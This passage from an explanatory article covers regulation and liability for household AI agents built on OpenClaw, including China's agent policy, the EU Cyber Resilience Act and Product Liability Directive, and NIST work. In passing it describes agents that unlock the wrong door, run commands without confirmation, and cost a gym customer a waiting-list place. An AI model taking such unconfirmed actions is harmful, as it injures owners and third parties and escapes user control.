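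In May, three Chinese authorities issued a broader policy on agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates. The policy calls for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for users, decisions that need their authorisation and decisions an agent may make alone, with users keeping the final say. It provides for registration, testing and product recalls in sensitive sectors, and relies more on self-assessment for entertainment and office work. It leaves much of the detail to later rules and standards, and doesn't make clear which category a household door lock falls into.

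### European law and American standards

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets mandatory security requirements for products with digital elements, including software. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product, explicitly including software, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Each member state implements the directive through its own legislation, so the details can differ between countries.

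| | Cyber Resilience Act | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in the texts adopted in 2024 | Reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents from 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Member states must have national rules by 9 December 2026, for products that reach the market after that date |
| Open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity | No manufacturer's duties | Excluded |
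| Organisations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use | Lighter duties as "stewards", with no administrative fines | No separate category |
| A company that builds open-source software into its product | Full duties for the product | Can be liable for a defect in that software |

The Cyber Resilience Act requires a secure default configuration. It also lists smart door locks and general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes among its "important products", which face stricter assessment before sale. A company that sells a hub with an OpenClaw-based assistant in Europe after December 2027 may therefore struggle to justify letting the assistant run every command without asking the user. The OpenClaw Foundation's status under the Act depends on how it supplies and funds the software. It might count as an open-source steward, but free distribution alone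 doesn't determine this.

The liability directive covers injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. This could include lost family photographs. Theft through a door that an assistant wrongly opened is a harder case, and the injured person would normally still have to show that a defect caused the loss.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comments on the security of AI agents, and in February it announced an initiative on agent standards. NIST's standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The joint guidance refers organisations to NIST's existing frameworks for AI risk and network security, but describes the standards relevant to agents as immature.

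### When the owner assembles the system

A household assistant may combine free software from OpenClaw, a paid model, a messaging app, a skill by an anonymous author and a lock from a hardware company. Each part might work as its supplier intended while the combined system unlocks the wrong door. If one company sells the whole system, an injured customer knows which company to pursue first, but an owner who assembled it herself may have to show which part was defective. There may be no defect if she connected a lock to software that runs commands without asking for confirmation.

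OpenClaw is licensed without any warranty. Its documentation calls it "both a product and an experiment" and says that no setup is perfectly secure. This wording doesn't necessarily override consumer law, but the developers almost certainly expect the owner to choose the limits. IMDA similarly says that users should accept the risks intentionally, not through default settings they overlooked.

The owner may also be answerable to other people. The gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Whether the owner, the assistant's supplier or the gym would owe that customer anything depends on national law and on facts that the Australian notice doesn't give. In many countries, a court would ask whether each of them had taken reasonable care. An owner who had kept a dated record of limits, tests and later changes could show this more easily than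 one who had left everything on its default settings, but the record would not excuse giving the assistant access it never needed.
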